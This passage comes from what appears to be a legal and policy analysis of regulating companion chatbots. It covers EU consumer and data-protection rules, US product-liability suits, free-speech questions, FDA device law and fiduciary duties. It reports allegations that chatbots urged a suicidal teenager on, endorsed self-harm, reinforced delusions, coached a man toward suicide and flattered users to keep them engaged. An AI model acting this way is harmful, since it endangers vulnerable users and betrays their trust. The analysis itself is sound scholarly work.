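The objection to vague terms is more serious. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could describe books and television (ITIF, 2026). Kirk's trial only partly answers this objection. It linked a chatbot's warmth to users' attachment but found no damage to their health, so it gives regulators no obvious point at which use becomes excessive. A rule that named specific behaviour, such as a chatbot pleading after a user says goodbye, would avoid the problem.

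According to 东方财富网, the Commission's impact assessment estimates continuing costs to business of €678 million a year and benefits to consumers of €13.7 billion a year, a ratio of about 20 to 1. Both figures cover the whole act, including subscriptions and online shopping, and the benefits include a value for wasted time. They are therefore almost no help in judging whether regulating companion chatbots would be worth the cost.

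Critics also worry about how the act fits with the KIDS Act, which would require providers to avoid simulated relationships likely to make minors dependent. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. If the final versions define the term differently, a provider could have to judge the same feature by two standards. For example, it would have to remove a clinging persona for a 17-year-old but give an 18-year-old a way to switch it off. Ströbele Romero (2026) warns in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that one of the new rules could end up like cookie banners, which people click away without reading.

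Researchers and campaigners had asked for protection that does not depend on users. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, blamed manipulative design on business models that reward engagement and on companies having more power and information than users. EDRi's *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026) called for fairness by design and by default. The proposal lengthens the blacklist of banned practices but does not require fairness by default for adults.

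An off switch is further from what specialists in companion chatbots want. Fraser and colleagues proposed an open-ended duty of care, Morrin and colleagues wanted safety tests that follow a conversation over weeks, and Moore and colleagues wanted providers to share anonymised reports of harm. An off switch does none of this, and it would not give a regulator the records needed to tell whether heavy users ever press it.

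### Data protection and the Replika case

European data protection law offers a second route, because it applies whether or not anyone is selling anything. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, to use the data fairly and to explain how. The company usually needs explicit consent to use information about health, sexuality or political opinions, which is common in conversations with companion chatbots.

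In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind the Replika app, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Replika had no real age check and gave children replies unsuitable for their age. The Garante was also concerned that an app designed to affect people's moods could increase the risks to users who were still developing or emotionally fragile.

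In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using data, had given users inadequate information and had failed to check ages even though it said minors could not use the service. The age checks Luka added later had flaws. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

The case shows how quickly a data protection authority can act. The authority issued its first order without needing proof that Replika had injured anyone, years before the first American state sued a companion provider. Such speed is hard on people who are already attached, such as the users who mourned when Replika removed erotic roleplay the same month. An authority that orders a companion offline should therefore consider giving adults some warning.

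But the findings against Luka concerned its paperwork, notices and age checks. They did not limit how a companion chatbot may treat an adult, so a provider could correct all three problems and keep the same clinging persona. The GDPR's fairness principle might support a broader case, for example against an app that used a man's memories of his wife to keep him talking, but authorities have seldom tested it that way.

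Restricting personal data would also do little about political persuasion, since personal details added very little to chatbots' effect in the largest experiments.

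## Is a chatbot's output a product, a service or speech?

Families of people who died or became ill after long chatbot conversations are also suing providers, and the courts must decide whether those providers supplied a product, a service or speech. The leading American ruling treats the design of a companion app as a product, but not the ideas its characters express. It leaves open whether the characters' words are protected speech. No appeals court appears to have ruled on either point. In the EU, a new directive classifies software as a product but doesn't cover every kind of harm.

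### What each label changes

Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove carelessness, while someone injured by a service usually does. The First Amendment can limit both kinds of claim, because a court uses state power when it makes a company pay damages for its words. Courts can still punish some speech, such as defamation and fraud.

More than one of these labels can fit the same thing. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher of an encyclopedia of wild mushrooms was not strictly liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on the book. The court reasoned that product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. A chatbot discussing grief is more like the book, but it is more like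 a chart when someone relies on it for the dose of a medicine.

The prevailing American view has been that software is not a product, as McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain. In 2023 a California judge took that view of social media platforms but allowed negligence claims against them to continue, so a family can still have a case if a court rejects the product label. The label remains valuable to families because, as Rinkerman (2026) notes in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, courts have awarded punitive damages in product cases where a company knew of an increased risk but failed to conduct adequate safety studies.

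### The case of Sewell Setzer

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it had to treat her allegations as true.

According to those allegations, Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, left his school basketball team and wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked the character what would happen if he came home to it immediately. It urged him to, and he died by suicide soon afterwards.

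In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The complaints about its design were that it did not check ages, had no way to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and did not let users exclude indecent material. She separated these from the complaints about its content, which concerned sexual conversations and remarks about suicide.

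She also allowed the negligence claims to proceed, reasoning that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control it. Google could be liable too, as the alleged maker of a component. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, fears that this could make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable for what others build with it. The ruling was narrower, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to this app and played a substantial part in integrating it.

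Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the characters' output was speech. In July 2025 she refused to allow an immediate appeal. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on undisclosed terms, according to ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts need not follow.

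### A role-play that doesn't stop

Suppose a 15-year-old is acting out a story in which a companion chatbot plays a knight. He writes that he himself, not his character, wants to die. The chatbot stays in its role, calls this a noble end and continues the story. If he later harmed himself, his family could argue that the app had a design defect:

1. The company built an app that could not leave a role-play when its user was in danger.
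2. A safer design was available. A separate program could have checked each message for signs of suicidal intent, made the chatbot drop the character and referred the boy to a crisis service.
3. The missing safeguard was a cause of his injury.

California courts use two tests for such a defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, and once the family has shown that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits were greater. The family would have a strong case under the second test, because an interruption has few drawbacks and many companies already provide one.

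The company would reply that the knight's ideas caused the harm. Courts have repeatedly dismissed suits that blamed suicides or killings on songs, films and games, and a novelist would not be liable for writing the same scene. Goldman goes further and says there is no real line between design and content, because nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app says. Conway's reasoning is open to this objection, because she wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design defects, and a lawyer could say that about almost any bad reply.

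The line can still be useful if the court looks at what the family wants the company to change. The company could add an age check, a break in the role-play or an alert to a trained person and still offer the same tragic story to an adult novelist, but it could not do so under a rule that the knight must never speak well of death. Sycophancy is harder to place because training a model on users' thumbs-up clicks is a design choice whose effect appears entirely in the model's words.

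Causation can be hard to prove even when the design was plainly poor. In his last messages, as the ruling quotes them, Sewell wrote about coming home and did not mention suicide. A filter for dangerous words would have missed these messages, so Garcia would probably have had to show that a safer system would have connected them with his earlier ones.

### Raine and the rulings of 2026

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim strict liability and negligence, both for defective design and for failure to warn. They also allege that OpenAI once had its models refuse to discuss self-harm but later instructed them to continue the conversation. If true, that was a design decision, though not necessarily a bad one, since clinicians worry that ending such a conversation abruptly may also do harm. What the model said as the conversation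 continued is a harder question for OpenAI.

OpenAI answered that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). A jury could take those referrals as evidence that the safeguard worked, or that the system kept detecting the danger and continued anyway.

In February 2026 the Superior Court of California in San Francisco ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, be managed together (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The order did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm, according to *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026). *Another Week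 of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits from October that the lawyers expect to join the group.

Other courts made decisions in 2026, most of them procedural:

| Case | Is it about design or words? | What had happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg against OpenAI | Design and missing warnings | In April a federal judge refused to pause the case |
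| Alleged stalking victim against OpenAI | Access to ChatGPT | In April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing |
| Starbuck against Google | Words | In July a judge refused to dismiss the case |
| Gavalas against Google | Mainly design | In May Google asked the court to dismiss the case |
| Joshi against OpenAI | Both | In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case |

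Soelberg killed his mother and himself. The federal case concerns his death and a separate state case concerns hers, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In the stalking case, Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports the woman's claim that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her. The judge's order to keep the account blocked restricted who could use the product without restricting the chatbot's output.

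The Delaware Superior Court's ruling in *Starbuck v. Google* (2026) is the clearest about an AI's words. Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing over false statements that he says Google's AI made about him. Defamation law has always dealt with words, so he does not need to prove that the AI is a product. Few people harmed by companion chatbots could sue for defamation, because flattery and encouragement seldom involve a false statement that damages someone's reputation.

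The *Gavalas* case could lead to the next important ruling on chatbot design. The suit alleges that Gemini, Google's chatbot, told a Florida man that he could leave his body to join it in the metaverse, and told him to leave goodbye letters when he expressed doubts (Mekelburg, Metz and Arroyo, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, 2026). Google argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable for product liability claims, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a company chooses how its chatbot responds to a crisis, even if it can't predict each sentence the chatbot writes.

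Joshi's husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University, and she says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. In her complaint, she objects to the information ChatGPT gave him and to the lack of any system for passing dangerous conversations to a human. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Her second objection fits a design claim better, but addressing it would require providers to monitor conversations and decide when to report their users.

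### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive states that software is a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and so avoids the American argument over that question. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A chatbot already on the market by then will stay under the 1985 rules until its provider substantially modifies it. Providers update their models so often that courts may soon have to decide which updates are substantial modifications.

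A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but he does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, whether it continues to learn and what its intended users need, so a companion chatbot for teenagers would have to meet teenagers' needs.

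The directive covers these kinds of damage:

- death and physical injury
- medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property other than the product itself, unless people use that property only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work.

A widower whose companion chatbot left him sad and short of sleep would probably have no claim. He might have one if a doctor diagnosed depression that needed treatment, though his bereavement would again make the cause hard to prove. If the woman who resigned on a chatbot's advice suffered no injury, she could not recover her lost wages under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial loss.

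The rules on evidence help claimants more than the definition of a product does. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered. The proposed KIDS Act could create such a rule for emotional dependence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely, and the company then has to prove otherwise.

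A provider can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. It generally can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after release if the defect resulted from an update, or the lack of a safety update, within its control. The maker of a defective model can be liable alongside the company that built a companion app on it.

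The argument about ideas is also available in Europe, but in a narrower form. Under the directive's recitals, information is not a product, and the rules do not apply to the content of files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021, under the old directive, that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had left grated horseradish on her skin for hours because the paper had printed "hours" instead of "minutes". A provider could compare its chatbot to the newspaper, but the comparison is weaker for the knight, because the family would be complaining about a missing safeguard in the software that produced the text.

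### Whose speech is it?

Character.AI relied mainly on listeners' rights, the idea that the First Amendment protects receiving speech as well as speaking. That argument doesn't require identifying a speaker. A user may value a conversation with a fictional character whether or not anyone wrote the lines, and a government that could freely censor AI answers could control much of what people learn. Goldman is uneasy about celebrating the right to receive speech when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and used it for self-harm. He also thinks the company neglected a stronger argument, its own right to publish.

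Garcia replied that output is speech only if it reflects a human intention to communicate. She cited a 1983 case in which an appeals court declined to give constitutional rights to Blackie, a talking cat. The company called the precedent misplaced, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The case doesn't help either side much, because the company was claiming rights for itself and its users, not for its software.

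Conway found more support in a 2024 Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett suggested that an algorithm carries out a platform owner's expressive choice when it removes posts expressing a view the owner wants to exclude. She was less sure that this is true when the owner asks an AI to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to decide what counts as hateful. A companion chatbot seems closer to the second case, since nobody at the company chose the sentence the user read.

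The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free-speech organisation, criticised Conway for taking too narrow a view of AI output. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong, and Goldman says that words strung together are speech by definition. These critics have the better argument about most conversations. A chatbot that explains a constitution or tells a story does what books do, and a state ban on its criticising the governor would raise an obvious free-speech problem even though no person wrote the criticism.

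Even if a chatbot's output is speech, courts still have to decide how much protection its design deserves. The more a provider claims that it shaped a persona to express its own message, the stronger its speech claim becomes, but the harder it is to deny responsibility for how the persona treats a suicidal child. Courts could protect the ideas in a conversation and still treat the lack of an age check or crisis response as ordinary business conduct.

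### Advice, sales talk and required notices

American law protects some kinds of speech more than others. States can license doctors and punish malpractice, but in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. In 2026 it ruled for a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, holding that the ban regulated speech when all she did was talk with clients. A state can therefore more easily defend a law that bars chatbots from falsely claiming to be licensed therapists than one that dictates what they may say about a user's feelings.

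Commercial speech, mainly speech that proposes a transaction, gets less protection, and misleading commercial speech gets none. A companion chatbot engages in misleading commercial speech if it falsely tells a user that it will disappear unless he renews his subscription. If it only says that it missed him, it is probably not proposing a transaction, even though the provider profits when he stays.

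Governments can also require businesses to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A notice that a chatbot is an AI easily qualifies. California's required notice that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors is more open to challenge, because providers must state a judgement about their product that they may dispute.

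### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act covers only information that someone else provided, so it probably doesn't protect replies that a chatbot composes itself. The Section 230 defence is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page. It might also cover part of a character that a user wrote and shared, but Garcia alleged that even custom characters depended mainly on the company's own programming and training. According to Rinkerman, Joshi tries to rebut the defence in advance in her complaint, so her case may test it.

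### Which duties would survive a challenge?

No court appears to have ruled on whether a companion chatbot statute violates the First Amendment. The closest disputes concern social media. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law on addictive feeds for minors but blocked a rule about hiding the number of likes on a post. In November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok sued to block a California law on social media addiction, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026). The federal government may oppose state laws too. The December 2025 executive order also lets agencies withhold some funding from states that keep laws the Justice Department has challenged, according to ABA Journal.

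If courts decide that chatbot output is protected speech, the main duties would probably fare as follows:

| Duty | Likely strength | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Very strong | It is a short factual statement |
| Refer suicidal users to a crisis service | Strong | The state has a compelling interest and the burden is small |
| Remind minors to take a break | Fairly strong | It leaves the conversation itself alone |
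| Check ages before providing sexual material | Fairly strong | In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites |
| Check ages before all companion conversations | Uncertain | It burdens adults who want lawful speech |
| Ban flattery, opinions or emotional appeals to minors | Weak | It depends on what the chatbot says |

New York's ban on chatbot features for minors is the state law most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Several of its prohibitions depend on content, so the state might have to show that they are the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the research showed that the games were correlated with aggression but didn't prove that they caused it. Much of the evidence on companion chatbots and isolation is also correlational. Kirk's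 trial was randomised, but it studied only adults.

A state could reduce this risk by writing rules about what the software does at a particular moment. It could require a chatbot to accept a user's goodbye, or to leave a role-play when the user is in danger, without deciding which opinions or feelings the chatbot may express. A challenger could still argue that these rules regulate content, but the state could defend each one with direct tests of the software.

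Private suits may test the statutes before any constitutional challenge does. In November 2026 the family of a 13-year-old girl sued Google, alleging that Gemini had helped her plan her suicide. She used the company's AI search feature on a school laptop, and by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The suit combines claims of defective design with a claim under California's companion chatbot law (EdTech Law Center, *Emma v. Google*, 2026). To win the claim under that law, the family will have to persuade the court that a search feature can count as a companion chatbot.

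## Should chatbots that advise people carry an adviser's duties?

Therapists and financial advisers owe duties to the people they advise, and can lose their licences for breaking them. Chatbots give advice on the same subjects, but their providers seldom owe users similar duties. Medical device law covers a chatbot mainly when its provider offers it as a treatment. State laws on therapy bots reach somewhat further, but a general duty of loyalty to users is still a proposal. The strongest case is for narrow rules on conflicts of interest, because a regulator can apply them without deciding what is good for each user.

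### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. Congress has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. In *General Wellness* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it distinguishes the two. A company may claim that its app helps people manage stress, but a claim that it helps treat an anxiety disorder takes the app outside the wellness policy. The company can mention anxiety if it claims only that tracking sleep, work and exercise may help people live well with it.

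Some software may count as a medical device, but the FDA considers its risk low and does not enforce the device rules. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, gave the example of an app that offers a "Skill of the Day" to patients with diagnosed anxiety. An app that delivers behavioural therapy alongside a clinician's treatment does need the agency's permission.

The wellness policy covers only low-risk products, so the FDA could refuse to apply it to a chatbot that reinforces delusions. Even then, the chatbot would be a device only if its maker intended it for a disease or condition. The policy's examples of risky products are lasers, implants and sunlamps, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* says the policy does not specifically address AI.

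The FDA can infer a maker's intention from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale, as well as from the maker's claims. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 relies more on what the maker says in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Its recitals exclude software for lifestyle and well-being, and general-purpose software even when people use it in healthcare. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held, under earlier rules, that a system for recording brain activity was a medical device only if its maker intended it for a medical purpose.

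Suppose a woman with an anxiety disorder asks a general assistant to take her through cognitive behavioural therapy every evening. The provider sells the assistant for many purposes and does not advertise it as a treatment, so EU device law almost certainly does not apply. The FDA could try to argue from the assistant's design that it has a medical purpose, for example if the provider had trained it on therapy sessions. Crisis safeguards should not count as evidence of a medical purpose, because providers would then have a reason to remove them. The FDA has not tried to make such an argument, and MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots were outside the agency's purview.

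### What the FDA's advisers recommended

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health, according to FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, so it left out the products most people use.

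FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical prescription chatbot that gives therapy to adults with major depression who are not seeing a therapist. Members saw a benefit for people in rural areas and others with little access to care. They wanted a clinician to examine each patient first, in case a physical illness or drug use explained the symptoms, and to agree on a plan with the patient in case the depression got worse. The chatbot would make clear that it was not a human therapist and could have a single button for reaching help.

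The committee was more cautious when the FDA asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription and letting it diagnose users on its own. Members were more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators, and warned that patients could form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot. They also said developers should design a separate version for each age group of children.

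Members also doubted that a waiting list was a suitable comparison in such trials. The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot, in which patients using Therabot improved, made this comparison. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College, whose team built Therabot, told the committee that early versions trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective replies, so the team trained it on material written by experts. A general assistant has had no such preparation, which is another reason not to apply Therabot's results to it.

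Members of the public disagreed about the distinction between wellness and medicine, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, argued that the distinction fails because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Sneha Dave, of the patient group Generation Patient, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices. Thomas Hull, of the company Slingshot AI, replied that well-designed wellness chatbots are low-risk under the existing rules. Slingshot's app, Ash, repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose them.

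Zuckerman's point fits the evidence that harmful conversations develop over weeks. But Dave's remedy would require medical evidence for every companion, including those that people use only for fun. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, warned that device status could also protect companies, which could cite the FDA's authorisation in their defence when injured users sued.

### What the FDA has done since

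The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA considers how much a device does by itself, from providing information to taking action, and how serious a wrong output could be. Therapy chatbots don't fit this scheme well. Talking is the treatment in therapy, so a chatbot that only talks may not belong at the safer end of the first scale.

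Because nobody can test every conversation, the paper suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, with examinations, supervision and public reporting. It also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. MedTech Dive reports that developers of general models could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models to help the agency judge devices that other companies build on them.

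None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a request for feedback, which closed on 19 October. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked the FDA not to call software a "device" unless it meets the statutory definition. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

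The FDA is running a pilot that lets companies collect data from real patients without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device, though it had listed guidance on evidence for digital mental health devices as "under construction".

### Does studying a chatbot make it a medical device?

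Goutbeek argues that device law also obstructs research. In his account, anyone who wants to study a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients must classify it as a medical device and meet registration and approval requirements, even though the same patients can already use it at home without oversight. As a result, regulators may never get the evidence they need.

The rules only partly support this objection. The EU regulation defines a clinical investigation as a study of the safety or performance of a device, and the American rules on device trials have a similar starting point. A study does not turn a product into a device just by measuring its effect on health. What matters is whether someone intends the product for a medical purpose, which depends on the kind of study:

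- **Observing existing use.** Researchers can interview patients about the chatbots they already use, or analyse their chat logs, as Moore's team did. This does not give the chatbot a medical purpose.
- **Testing a treatment.** If researchers give patients a chatbot to relieve their depression, the device rules probably apply, even if the company that made the chatbot never intended that use.
- **Testing for harm.** Researchers might randomly assign patients a warm or a cold companion to see which makes them more dependent. Nobody intends to treat anything, so on a plain reading the chatbot is still not a device. An ethics committee might nevertheless apply the device rules to be safe.

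Even researchers who test a treatment do not need the approval required to sell it. The EU and the United States both allow supervised trials of unauthorised devices. In the United States, a trial with significant risks needs the FDA's permission, while a less risky one mainly needs an ethics board's approval. Meeting these requirements still takes time and money, and uncertainty about the third kind of study could discourage a small research group.

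The objection is stronger for companies. A provider that tests whether its companion relieves depression creates evidence that it intends the companion as a treatment, and it can avoid creating that evidence by not running the test. Goutbeek wants the law to let academics and clinicians study chatbots without coming under the device rules. For studies of harm, regulators could achieve much of this by confirming that the rules do not apply. A complete exemption for trials of treatments would be harder to defend, because it would remove safeguards for people who are already ill.

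### Illinois bans what Utah permits

States license therapists, so they can act where the FDA does not. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight state laws specifically on mental health chatbots, in Delaware, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont. These laws are separate from the clauses on professional titles in companion chatbot laws.

Illinois has one of the strictest laws on AI therapy. Since August 2025 the state has barred companies from providing or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with a client's consent, to transcribe sessions, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions or detect clients' emotions. The law exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials that don't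 claim to be therapy. Penalties reach $10,000 per violation.

Utah's HB 452, also from 2025, permits mental health chatbots on certain conditions. The law covers generative AI that converses with users much as a therapist would, if the provider claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. The provider must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and label advertisements. It generally may not sell or share what users tell the chatbot, and it may not use a conversation to decide which other products to advertise. A provider that involves licensed therapists, tests the chatbot regularly and files its safety policy with the state gains a defence against some legal claims. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* considers this approach more reasonable than broad restrictions on companions.

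The table shows how these laws would probably apply to a general assistant that someone asks for help with anxiety.

| What happens | Federal device law | Illinois | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant suggests a breathing exercise before an exam | Not a device | Allowed as self-help | Probably outside the law |
| At a user's request, it runs weekly therapy sessions for an anxiety disorder | Probably not a device unless the provider intended this use | Arguably banned | Arguably covered, and allowed on conditions |
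| The provider advertises it as a treatment for anxiety disorders | A device that needs authorisation | Banned | Covered, but still needs federal authorisation |

The weekly sessions are the difficult case. Illinois defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, so its regulator could argue that the provider is supplying therapy regardless of how it advertises the tool. The provider would reply that the tool is a general one and that the user chose to treat it as a therapist. Utah's test is what a reasonable person would believe, and a notice that reads "I am not a therapist" may not settle that question if the assistant then behaves like one for eight weeks.

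Utah's approach fits the evidence better. Illinois's ban protects people from bad therapy, but it also denies them chatbots like Therabot, and those who can't afford a therapist may turn to a general assistant that nobody has tested as a treatment. The ban may also be harder to defend under the First Amendment, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that talking with clients can be protected speech. However, Utah largely trusts providers to write and follow their own safety policies, and neither law clearly helps lonely people whose companion chatbot never mentions therapy.

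### A duty of loyalty

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that some online companies should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He compared these companies to fiduciaries, who must act in the interests of the people who rely on them, as doctors and lawyers must. Balkin argued that the companies are in a similar position because they invite people's trust and collect sensitive information, while users can't see how the companies use it.

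These duties would be narrower than a doctor's. A company could still sell advertisements and would not have to look after every part of a user's life. But it could not encourage someone to trust it and then use what it learned against them. These duties suit companion chatbots even better than the social networks and search engines Balkin had in mind, because people tell these chatbots things they might tell a therapist.

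A duty of loyalty could forbid three practices that other laws have trouble with:

- **Hidden commissions.** A chatbot could not recommend a hotel because the hotel had secretly paid its provider.
- **Flattery that serves engagement.** A provider could not train its model to agree with users because agreement kept them talking, if it knew that this made the advice worse. Accidental flattery would fall more naturally under the duty of care.
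- **Using confidences against the user.** A companion app that knew a widower was loneliest on Sunday nights could not use this to time a plea to renew his subscription.

A duty of loyalty could also spare users from having to prove harm. Under traditional fiduciary law, a client can often recover an adviser's secret profit without proving a loss. If legislators gave chatbot users the same remedy, the widower could claim the money the company made from the plea without proving that the plea had damaged his health. Proving that damage is the main obstacle under the AI Act and American consumer law.

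### Can a company be loyal to its users and its shareholders?

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, criticized the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their best-known argument is that a duty of loyalty to users could conflict with the fiduciary duties that directors of most large American technology companies already owe to the company and its shareholders. For example, a feature might be bad for users but increase profits. Khan and Pozen doubted that the law could add a second loyalty without saying which one came first.

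They also argued that the conflict of interest was part of the business. A doctor can earn a living without making patients sicker, but a social network that sells targeted advertising profits from collecting more data and holding people's attention. A strict duty would force such a company to change its business, while a weak one would achieve little and might distract lawmakers from limiting the company's power directly.

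Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must already keep their companies within the law, even when breaking it would be profitable. He argued that a statutory duty to users would be one more legal limit. The law professor Andrew Tuch also rejected the company-law objection in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021). Investment firms, for example, have shareholders and still owe duties to their clients.

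The replies largely answer the argument about directors, provided that legislators make the duty to users explicit, but they answer the argument about business models less well. Goutbeek points out that a fixed subscription rewards a provider for meeting users' needs in few messages, whereas advertising rewards longer conversations and more intimate data. He therefore wants both a duty of care and a structural rule that requires a provider either to keep advertisements out of an assistant or to show that the assistant does not simulate empathy or respond to therapeutic concerns.

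### Applying loyalty to AI assistants

In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues treat loyalty as a matter of degree. An AI system is more loyal if its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose the rest and put users' interests first. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Benthall and Shekman set out a procedure for building loyal systems. Designers identify the people the system serves and what is in their interests, then build it to serve those interests, and auditors check the result.

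Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains why it may be difficult to hold a chatbot itself to an adviser's duties. Employers keep human agents loyal through incentives, supervision and the threat of penalties. These methods may not work on software that acts very quickly, on a large scale and for reasons that are hard to interpret. This is a good reason to place any legal duty on the provider, which controls the training and can respond to a fine.

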